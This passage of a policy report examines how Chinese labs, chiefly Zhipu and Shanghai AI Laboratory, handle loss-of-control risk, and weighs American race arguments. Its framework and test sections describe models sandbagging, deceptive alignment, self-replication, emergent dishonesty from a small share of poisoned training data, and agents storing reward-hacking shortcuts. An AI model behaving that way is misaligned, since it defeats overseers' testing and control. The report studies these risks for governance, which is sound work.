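| Risk above the company's own limit | A written policy to notify a regulator | Where the limit is |
| Emergencies | A response plan, a live drill and a tested way to withdraw a model | Copies of the weights on other people's computers |
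| Model reasoning | Should be readable by people | Whether Zhipu's training keeps it readable |

The Institute asked Zhipu whether it had a plan to keep the AGI it was trying to build "controllable, safe and beneficial". Zhipu chose "Yes, internally" over answers saying that it had no plan or was still working on one. When the Institute asked why the plan was unpublished, Zhipu replied that the field was developing rapidly and "there are still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions".

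This is probably the most direct explanation any of the four labs has given for saying so little. Zhipu didn't mention regulation, politics or competition, but a company that feared its government would be unlikely to tell a foreign institute.

Uncertainty is a fairly weak reason for publishing nothing, because a developer can publish an imperfect plan and revise it. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, has reached version 3.1. But the Institute's reviewers criticised the leading American developers for weakening their plans. A company that expects to change its mind can avoid that criticism by keeping its plan private.

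Zhipu's answer about its safety team makes a detailed AGI plan seem less likely. The Institute had asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. Zhipu listed only product safety work, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers that detect harmful requests. Someone outside the safety team may have written the plan, but "many uncertainties" sounds more like unfinished work. Zhipu probably has some internal document on the subject, but it is less likely to have one that specifies when engineers should stop training a dangerous model.

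Zhipu's answer about task-specific fine-tuning is more surprising. In this kind of test, testers deliberately train a model in a dangerous skill to see how dangerous it could become. The Institute listed biology, chemistry, persuasion, cyber-offence, and deceptive alignment or autonomy. Zhipu chose only the last category, which is the closest to loss of control. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well because it is being watched while it pursues other aims. OpenAI reported doing no fine-tuning tests of this kind on GPT-5.5, partly because it doesn't release that model's weights. If Zhipu's answer is accurate, it has experimented on one of the central problems in superintelligence safety and told the public almost nothing about it.

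Zhipu also says it must notify a regulator if testing shows that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. This implies that it has set such a limit, as a frontier safety framework would require. Zhipu didn't choose the Institute's stricter option, under which a company would also tell the public once it was safe to do so. The public might therefore not learn of a danger that Zhipu had reported to the regulator.

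Zhipu supported two of the Institute's three principles on model reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and people can monitor those steps for signs of trouble if the text is readable and accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Training a model to remove suspicious thoughts may teach it to hide them. Zhipu agreed that developers should keep reasoning readable and avoid training that encourages concealment, but it did not endorse the third principle, that companies should disclose how their training affects the reasoning. OpenAI endorsed only the principle about concealment, so Zhipu's stated position on this issue went further than OpenAI's.

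Zhipu apparently also has formal controls on its own staff's use of new models. They include keeping records for at least 30 days, looking for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world, and intervening in suspicious outputs as they appear. The tests before internal use cover scheming and AI research ability, but are less strict than those before a public release. The Institute credits Zhipu with some "internal-deployment threat mitigation", which fits this account. These controls would go beyond the filing rules.

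The reviewers were not convinced that all this amounted to a strategy, and they gave Zhipu the same failing grade for existential safety as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, two months after the Institute stopped collecting evidence, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights, while it assessed the model's security and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. It had learned to find software flaws by practising in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

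CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported that Zhipu had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its new model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only verified users were to have access to the most sensitive functions. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed Zhipu was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying the release of open weights.

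The delay was short. Moonshot had taken 11 days to publish the weights of Kimi K3 after announcing it, without presenting the gap as a safety measure. Zhipu also gave an approximate release date before it had finished testing, so it presumably expected to find nothing that would stop the release. The weights came out about two weeks later, according to ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026).

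Zhipu gave up most of its control over the model when it published the weights, and it acknowledged on X that it would be unable to govern how people modified or used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary guardrails with the policy at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of hacking. Zhipu's licence still requires some companies that sell access to the model to undergo a security review by Zhipu, if their revenue is above a certain level. This might make a large hosting company more careful, but it would do little to stop a criminal with the hardware to run the model.

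The announcement also had a commercial side, since a warning that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately makes the product look impressive. Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a challenger to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. By Zhipu's own measurements, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above the 83.8% reported for Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified these results when CNA published them.

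Unlike Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu trained for cyber skill and then tried to manage access. Zhipu argues that defenders need models with that skill, and it has some evidence. Guardrails prevented American models from helping Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2.

Zhipu's openness about the results didn't last, either. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, it opened a public site for the flaws its models had found. This appears to be the list it later took down.

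The staged release concerned misuse by people, so it is only indirect evidence about superintelligence. Still, Zhipu now has some practice withholding a model while it runs tests, and it announced a similar wait for GLM-5.4 in November. It could use the same procedure to test for deception or resistance to shutdown, provided a bad enough result would stop the release.

### Why Zhipu says more than its peers

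Regulation alone can't explain the difference between Zhipu and the other labs. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba file with the same regulator and signed the same domestic pledge, yet only Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and answered the survey. Regulation may still help explain why none of them has published a control plan.

The staged release also went beyond any known Chinese requirement. Zhipu may have been responding to July reports that officials were considering tighter controls on advanced models. But the other labs could have read the same reports, so Zhipu still had some choice about how to respond.

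Zhipu may say more than other labs because it came out of Tsinghua University. Several of the Chinese academics who speak publicly about loss of control work there, so Zhipu's founders probably learned about the subject early and had colleagues with foreign contacts. This might explain why Zhipu signed the Seoul text before any other Chinese company. It doesn't explain why MiniMax, which apparently has no direct ties to Tsinghua, signed later. Tsinghua graduates also work at other Chinese start-ups that say less.

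Foreign customers give Zhipu another reason to talk about safety. The Biggish reports that American restrictions have pushed the company towards South-East Asia and the Middle East, where it sells servers with its models already installed and presents itself as following international safety standards. Chang reports in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that Zhipu's shares rose 32.8% in one day in June, when the launch of GLM-5.2 coincided with an order from Washington to suspend top American models overseas. A foreign bank looking to replace an American model would want to know how Zhipu tests its own.

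But foreign demand doesn't explain all of the evidence. KGI describes Zhipu's main business as private installations for governments and companies, and MiniMax as the one built around overseas expansion. Alibaba didn't answer the survey, even though Qwen is popular worldwide.

Investors are even less likely to be the reason Zhipu says more. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments long before it had public shareholders, and Alibaba has had public shareholders for years but says less than Zhipu. Zhipu, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas, did offer stock to large American institutions in a July 2026 share sale, and they may well ask about AI risk.

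In most of these episodes, Zhipu was responding to an outside request or requirement. Governments invited companies to sign a pledge, listing rules required a prospectus, and the Institute sent a questionnaire. Zhipu said much less about control on its own initiative, with GLM-5.3 the main exception. A handful of employees who deal with foreign organisations could account for much of the difference between Zhipu and its peers, even if the labs have no deeper disagreement about superintelligence.

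If so, the other labs could say as much as Zhipu with little risk. Zhipu has state backers and government customers to lose, yet it has suffered no visible punishment for telling foreigners that it has an AGI plan. This weakens the case that Chinese labs must say little about the subject, though publishing the plan might be riskier than mentioning it.

Zhipu's claim also counts against the explanation that the labs have no plan, but the claim is unverified and applies only to Zhipu. The company could make it more credible without publishing the whole plan by releasing the table of contents, saying who has the authority to halt a training run, or letting an outside evaluator read the plan under a confidentiality agreement.

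## Shanghai AI Laboratory's published framework

Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. Five months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also trains large models, published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI. The framework includes loss of control as one of its main categories of risk, sets lines that no model should cross, and calls for developers to suspend work on any model that crosses one. The laboratory depends on state support and should have been among the first to obey any unwritten rule against publishing on this subject, so the framework is evidence against such a rule.

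### A state-backed research institution

The laboratory opened in 2020 with the support of Shanghai's city government. It trains the Intern family of models and publishes the weights of many of them, so it faces some of the same technical problems as DeepSeek or Alibaba. But its funding is largely public, and it has no consumer product comparable to their chatbots.

Shanghai AI Laboratory therefore risks less by publishing a warning than a company does. If a company announces that its model might deceive people, it will lose some customers. At the laboratory, a paper on deceptive models is ordinary research that helps the researchers' careers.

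Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety should advance as fast as capability. The laboratory calls this the "AI-45° Law", because equal progress on the two would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph. No regulator enforces it, but it gives the laboratory's researchers an official reason to work on safety.

### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

The framework divides risks into misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks. Misuse includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and mass manipulation. Systemic risks include several AI agents colluding to commit fraud.

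A later companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), describes the six stages a developer should go through.

| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Identification | Finds and describes the ways a model could cause severe harm |
| Thresholds | Sets the boundaries of unacceptable risk |
| Analysis | Tests for warning signs before development, before release and afterwards |
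| Evaluation | Places the model in a green, yellow or red zone |
| Mitigation | Reduces the risk until it is acceptable |
| Governance | Makes committees and review boards answerable for the whole process |

The framework defines two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome, so it serves as an early warning.

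The developer works out how a threat could develop by considering three things together: the deployment environment (where the model runs and what it can reach), the threat source (which may be a criminal or the model itself), and the enabling capability (the skill without which the harm could not happen). A model that is fairly safe in a sealed test environment can be dangerous when it has a company's passwords.

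Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a test report that accompanied the framework's first version, explains what each zone means for developers. A developer can release a green-zone model routinely if it keeps monitoring the model. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A developer should suspend "development and/or deployment" of a red-zone model until it has reduced the risk enough.

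This is the stopping rule that the December 2024 commitments lack. However, the wording "and/or" would let a company withhold a red-zone model from the public, continue training it internally and still claim to have followed the rule. Suspending deployment alone would achieve little if the model might escape during training.

### Self-replication from start to finish

One of the loss-of-control risks is self-replication, which the laboratory defines as an agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the model's weights, the application code and the software they need to run.

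An unacceptable outcome might be copies of an AI agent spreading across machines where the developer can't find them or switch them off. A warning sign might be an agent completing the whole copying process in a test.

The developer then analyses how this could happen. An agent with access to other computers is a greater concern than one in a sealed sandbox. The threat could come from the model itself, if it has acquired aims its developer didn't intend. The model would also need several skills, including finding its own weights, setting up a new machine and fixing any problems along the way.

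In the July 2025 tests, most models were in the green zone for self-replication. Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were in the yellow zone, and none was in the red. The laboratory later added scenarios with scarce resources and a constant threat of termination to test whether the agent would act to preserve itself.

A yellow result should lead to mitigation. According to Tse and colleagues, version 2.0 of the framework relies at this stage on identity checks for users, limits on a hosted model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how it runs. The first two mostly guard against customers who misuse the model. Only the third would do much about a model that copies itself, and it works only while the developer controls every copy of the weights. A risk committee or review board would then have to check that these measures were in place.

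The laboratory couldn't take the process that far, because other developers owned the models and had already released them. If the laboratory had rated DeepSeek's R1 red, it could have published the result, but neither it nor DeepSeek could have retrieved the copies people had downloaded.

### Version 2.0

The laboratory and Concordia AI released version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. It keeps the distinction between red and yellow lines and gives detailed red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion, and loss of control. A company that had begun following the first version probably would not have needed to start again.

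The companion document of November 2026 adds a fourth consideration, societal resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A model crosses a threshold when the other three considerations together exceed what society can absorb. Including resilience is sensible in principle, because a model that can hack is less dangerous once hospitals have fixed their software. But the document recommends judging the considerations together instead of testing each one separately, which would give a developer that wants to release a model considerable room to decide that society could cope.

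### The July 2025 tests

For its first report, the laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Six were from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek, and the rest from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The laboratory ran some of the general capability tests with Inspect, a free program from Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
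| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models were in the yellow zone |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most were green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most were green, some reasoning models yellow |
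| Collusion between agents | The laboratory assigned no zone |

The test for uncontrolled research looked for deceptive alignment. The deception tests covered lying under pressure and sandbagging, in which a model does badly in an evaluation to hide what it can do.

The persuasion result shows that crossing a yellow line has little practical effect. Under the framework, most of the chatbots tested should have had stronger safeguards and a controlled release, but they were already on the market, and no developer is known to have restricted one because of this report. The laboratory also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models.

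### Deception and agents that drift

The second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), covers newer models and focuses more on remedies. It lists 13 models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. DeepSeek is not on the list, but the laboratory tested two of its models in 2025. Across the two reports, a state-backed Chinese institution has therefore examined models from all four companies and published findings on loss of control.

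One new experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a small amount of bad material becomes dishonest on other subjects too. The researchers mixed misaligned examples into otherwise normal training data, and the effect appeared when these examples made up just 1–5% of the data. Reducing their proportion improved honesty only slightly, although the researchers recommend keeping it as low as possible.

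The 1–5% range seems worrying given that the filing standard lets a company use a data source if up to 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". The comparison is loose, because the standard is about forbidden content in raw data and the experiment was about misaligned examples added in later training. The regulator doesn't check for misaligned examples, so a data set could pass with none or with many.

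The researchers contaminated the data deliberately, so their experiment shows how sensitive a model can be to bad material but not how much of it the labs use. The experiment also doesn't show that the model planned to deceive anyone, since a model can give dishonest answers without such a plan.

A second group of tests covered what the researchers call "mis-evolution". Some agents save lessons from earlier tasks and build their own tools, so their behaviour can change after the developer finishes testing them. An agent that got a good score by skipping a safety check might store the shortcut and use it again. It might also reuse a tool that contains malicious code.

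Liu and colleagues describe the remaining levels of reward hacking and unsafe tool reuse as "non-negligible". Reminding the agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. This suggests that a developer can't rely on a safety reminder in the agent's instructions, and would have to inspect its memory and tools periodically.

These agents changed their notes and tools, whereas Eddie Wu of Alibaba has described a future system that changes its own parameters with every interaction. Such a system could presumably drift further, and its changes would be harder to inspect than a list of saved lessons. The laboratory's work is therefore closely related to a question that Alibaba has not publicly answered.

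Some of the findings were less alarming. The researchers followed agents running on OpenClaw, a popular agent program, as they talked to one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that this contact might not make the agents less safe. In the hacking tests, models solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they recovered poorly from their own errors. However, the researchers tested no models released after January 2026, and Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was much better at recovering when an attack failed.

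One training method reduced models' susceptibility to manipulation by up to 62.36%, as measured by how far their opinions shifted, without making them less capable. The remedies the researchers tried against dishonesty and drifting agents were all much less effective.

The 2025 summary table listed a zone for every risk except collusion, but the 2026 table has no zone column. This makes it harder to see whether any of the newer models had moved closer to a red line, which the zones were originally meant to show.

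### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

In 2025, Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform and began publishing regular measurements. The first report scored models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, on capability and safety in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

In a post about the launch, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI reported that its risk index had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The index tracks the highest score any model has reached so far, so it can never fall, and a single reckless developer can push it up. Grok, from the American company xAI, showed a sharp increase in loss-of-control risk, so the 50% rise may reveal little about China.

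Concordia AI found that the risk from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, but it didn't report a similar fall for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. Open-weight models were about as safe overall as closed ones, except for biological risks, so the Chinese labs' preference for open weights doesn't explain the difference.

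*AI Safety in China* reported that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. If models become more capable without becoming safer, the overall risk grows. In August the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had released a new version of the platform on 19 July, so a change in method could explain part of the increase.

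Concordia AI's platform uses substitute measures for loss of control, because nobody can safely observe a model escaping from human control. The 2025 report used a test of honesty, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on that test, and 30% of the models tested scored below 50. Stagnation in the loss-of-control scores could therefore mean that developers have stopped making progress on honesty, which would be worrying but is narrower than a failure to make progress on control.

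The split between misuse and loss of control matches what the companies do. Alibaba and Moonshot filtered dangerous material out of their training data, and Zhipu delayed a release to work on misuse. Customers and officials are much more likely to notice when a chatbot helps a criminal than when it slightly misrepresents its own abilities, so a developer gains less by fixing the misrepresentation.

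### What the counterexample shows

The laboratory doesn't seem to have suffered for publishing the framework. In March 2026, eight months after the first version, TC260 put Zhou, the laboratory's director, in charge of its new working group on AI safety. The government probably wouldn't have given Zhou a role in writing its standards if it wanted institutions to keep quiet about loss of control.

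The setting was also favourable. The month the framework came out, Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control of AI. Concordia AI reported that he made the remarks at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang had opened.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists loss of control, deception and self-replication among catastrophic and existential risks. It recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for these risks and maintaining the ability to shut a system down. It describes misuse, unreliable information and threats to critical systems as more pressing today. Zeng Yi led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

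So it is very unlikely that China bans publication on the subject outright. The authorities also tolerate Concordia AI's ratings, which makes it less plausible that the state reserves the subject for its own institutions.

The laboratory's decision to publish doesn't mean companies would publish as freely, because it has much less to lose commercially. It also avoided the most awkward part of the exercise by leaving its own Intern models out of both lists of tested models. A company that published its own framework would have to say what might be wrong with the product it sells and which test result would make it stop the next one.

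The framework's availability weakens the argument that companies are silent because they fear the state. A company worried about the government's reaction could announce that it was adopting a framework from a state-backed laboratory whose director leads a government working group. That would give it about as much political protection as a Chinese company could hope for. The expense of writing a policy is also a weaker excuse when a free one is available.

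A company that adopted the framework's red lines might have to delay a model while its competitors carried on, and the framework can't remove that commercial cost. The cost, or a lack of interest in the problem, explains the companies' behaviour better than a prohibition does.

Some executives may also feel that the laboratory is handling the risk of losing control of AI for everyone. If so, they are relying on an institution that tests their models after release and has no evident power to stop them.

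### Has any of the four labs adopted it?

None of the four companies is known to have adopted the framework as its own policy. A Tsinghua web page lists the 2025 test report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes the report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but doesn't name the institutions. Using the report's methods is also different from using its red lines to decide whether to release a product.

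METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, and none is Chinese. The list includes non-American companies such as Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. It was compiled before the latest Chinese documents, but none of those is a company policy.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have no visible connection with the framework except that their models have been tested. Alibaba Cloud employees contributed to the World Internet Conference's report, so at least some people at Alibaba have probably come across the idea of thresholds for catastrophic risk. But the report explicitly doesn't represent the position of any contributor's employer. This is convenient for a company, because its staff can take part in the discussion without committing it to anything.

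Zhipu has come closest. The companion document of November 2026, which adapts the framework to open-weight models, lists three Zhipu employees as contributors, alongside five people from Concordia AI. It recommends that developers fine-tune a model for dangerous tasks before release, to find out the worst an attacker could do with it, and that they treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. It also cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice.

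The document addresses developers in general and does not appear to commit Zhipu to following its recommendations. Its red-zone measures are also milder than in 2025. If an open-weight model crosses a red line, the document recommends suspending or postponing the release but does not mention halting development.

More importantly for superintelligence, Tse and colleagues deliberately left loss of control out of the risks they identify. They found no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes loss of control more likely than offering the same model as a closed service, and promise to add the risk if such evidence appears.

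That is a reasonable limit for a document about the extra risks of openness, and a developer is meant to use it with version 2.0, which covers loss of control. But the evidence may be more readily available than the document suggests. The document warns that people who fine-tune an open model with harmless data can accidentally weaken its safety training. In February 2026, nine months before the document came out, the laboratory's researchers reported that a small share of bad examples can make a model broadly dishonest.

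## What American race arguments infer from the silence

Some Americans use the gaps in what Chinese labs publish to argue against American restraint. Pieced together, their argument is that Chinese labs publish no plan for controlling superintelligence, so they don't care about the danger and won't slow down, and American restraint would therefore only give China the lead.

Each step has well-known defenders, but none of the writers discussed below makes all three. The evidence for the later steps is also mostly about the Chinese government, not the labs.

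### From missing publications to missing concern

In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months and one in which the two are about even. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that safety practices at Chinese labs fall short of those at American labs. As evidence, it says that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. That figure counts only published results, so it does not directly measure the labs' safety practices.

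The paper also cites direct tests. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is better evidence than a missing document because it measures what the model does, but it concerns misuse by people rather than loss of control.

Anthropic acknowledges that a growing number of researchers in China's labs and policy community are concerned about AI safety, but says their concern hasn't yet changed what the labs do.

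Remler (2026) goes further in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He writes that no technical papers on Chinese models mention testing for biological risks, and a few paragraphs later he concludes that Chinese developers "have done nothing to address them".

His own evidence contradicts this. He reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refuse harmful biological questions at high rates. He also reports that when three other developers moved to reasoning models, the share of such questions refused fell from 98% to 6% at Tencent and from 96% to 7% at ByteDance, and recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop. Remler suspects that the companies patch their models to match published scores. That may be right, but patching a model is still doing something about its safety. If the technical papers don't mention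 biological testing, these developers also did the work without writing it up, so their silence was weak evidence that they had done nothing.

Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, agrees that Chinese labs test far less for frontier risks than American ones, but he gives a different reason in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation recorded in May 2026. He says Chinese labs have so many compliance duties that they don't add voluntary tests, while American labs have historically had few duties and put more energy into voluntary work. If he is right, a Chinese lab might test less even if its staff worried as much as Anthropic's, though his explanation doesn't show that they do.

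### Whether Beijing would slow down

The most forceful case for the second step is about the Chinese government. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chris McGuire wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and led work on US-China AI policy at President Biden's National Security Council.

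McGuire argues that Beijing fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears what terrorists or criminals might do with a dangerous model. When the two governments held talks on AI in 2024, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about American controls on chip exports. He adds that China has a poor record on arms control, and that its leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into their first nuclear agreements.

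McGuire's argument would be about as strong if DeepSeek released a detailed safety framework, because it does not depend on what the labs publish.

McGuire writes that Beijing had long sought a dialogue on AI safety as a way to get technology. But Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had to push for the subject, and that Beijing responded coldly before deciding there was little downside. The Trump administration then mocked AI safety, so for a while Washington didn't want the talks either. It began to take the subject more seriously within about a month of learning what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, which suggests that a government's lack of interest in AI safety can end quickly.

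Sheehan's contacts told him in September 2025 that AI safety was on the Chinese government's agenda but that officials didn't yet know what they thought about it. By that account, the government had not settled on a refusal, though Sheehan has low expectations of any grand bargain.

Remler argues for treating the labs and the state as one because Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services, so any company can serve as an instrument of state power. He calls people who favour cooperation with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety. But if the Party can make any company obey, the labs' own indifference can't prevent an agreement that the Party wants to enforce. Their silence would then be even weaker evidence of whether China would slow down.

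Chinese labs and their government don't always want the same thing. Gewirtz points out that the labs want to buy Nvidia's chips, but Chinese regulators stop them.

### What restraint would give away

In an essay against safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the single greatest risk of AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration, telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In September 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*.

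These statements don't depend on the labs' silence either. Someone who believes the winner takes everything would oppose slowing down even if every Chinese lab had an excellent safety plan.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants America to stay ahead, but he doesn't conclude that it should go as fast as it can. On 12 September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, lists his three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally global coordination. The size of the American lead limits how far the democracies can slow down on their own. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" would come if China chose not to slow down.

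The third step also fits badly with Anthropic's and Remler's own accounts of how Chinese labs keep up. Both attribute much of China's progress to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. If distillation matters that much, a slower American frontier would give Chinese labs less to copy, so they would slow down somewhat too. They could still close the gap, but to get ahead they would have to do more of the work themselves.

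| Claim | Who makes it | Whom it is about | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices lag behind American ones | Anthropic | Labs | Few published evaluations, and tests with jailbreaks |
| Developers have done nothing about biological risks | Remler | Labs | No mention of such tests in technical papers |
| China won't negotiate in good faith | McGuire | Government | The 2024 talks and China's record on arms control |
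| Whoever wins AI wins | Trump | Countries | The rivalry itself |

### Would a larger lead help?

McGuire wants Washington to tighten chip controls until its lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24, while keeping a narrow dialogue open. Anthropic also thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. It adds that a close race makes companies in both countries release models faster, with less testing.

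Jeffrey Ding replied to Anthropic in his ChinAI newsletter with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which questions whether a large American lead would be safer. He cites a theoretical study of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. They found that when teams hide their progress, adding more teams makes the outcome worse at low levels of capability but better at high ones. This supports Ding only indirectly, because the finding is about the number of competitors and Anthropic's claim is about the distance between them. Still, a lab 18 months behind might feel more pressure to skip tests than one nearly level.

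Chinese researchers often complain about their shortage of chips. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) quotes two journalists who heard this complaint from nearly every researcher they met, but the quotation doesn't mention safety tests. The claim that the shortage leads to less testing comes from Graylin's unnamed contacts.

More chips would make testing easier, but they would also make it easier to train a more dangerous model, and nothing would oblige a lab to use them for tests. McGuire's account of the 2024 talks also gives Americans a reason to suspect that Chinese officials raise safety to get chips. But the controls do make cooperation harder. In WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the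 computing power that frontier models need.

### How the labs answered Amodei

In his essay, Amodei called for global cooperation but also proposed measures against China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

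Chinese officials and state media attacked the second part while accepting that the risk is real. Chen reported that the Global Times, in its "Cold War playbook" editorial, also said excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily complaining that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". China Daily also supported the planned safety dialogue between the two governments.

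DeepSeek has not commented, but one of its researchers, Liu Shengyu, wrote about Anthropic the day after the essay appeared. Liu works on kernels, the low-level programs that let chips run a model efficiently. In a post on his personal blog, he predicted that AI would match his work within six months to a year. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates his explanation of why he keeps going. If he slacked off, other companies' models would still improve and end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He also wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

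Liu was speaking for himself. According to Zhang, DeepSeek neither supported Liu's post nor asked him to take it down. NDTV Profit, relaying Nikkei Asia, also cites a DeepSeek engineer who rejected pacing, but this appears to be Liu again. The same report treats the release of 16 new Chinese models in one month as a sign that Chinese firms have little interest in slowing down. But a large model takes months to build, so developers had presumably started on most of the 16 before Amodei wrote anything.

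If Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu replied officially to the essay, the reply attracted little attention. Silence would be especially weak evidence that they are indifferent to its warnings, because a Chinese company that endorsed the essay would seem to endorse sanctions against itself.

The dialogue between the two governments gave the companies even less occasion to speak. The presidents agreed to it in May, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted that the format and the list of participants were still unclear. It collected the views of Chinese experts from universities and a state think tank, but none from the four labs.

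The race argument may be making the labs quieter. Zhang finds that Chinese technologists, who used to feel they had a lot in common with their American counterparts, are starting to see American talk of AI risk as hostility to China. Most comments on Liu's post supported him, and some dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. A researcher who proposed publishing a plan for handling loss of control might therefore seem to colleagues to be taking Anthropic's side.

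### How much silence proves

A made-up example shows how much the first step depends on what labs normally do. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a lab has a control plan and that it doesn't. A lab without a plan will almost always be silent, say 95% of the time, and will otherwise publish something vague that passes for a plan. Suppose a lab that does have a plan keeps quiet only 20% of the time, because the public and its competitors expect it to publish. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a silent lab has no plan:

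(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.83

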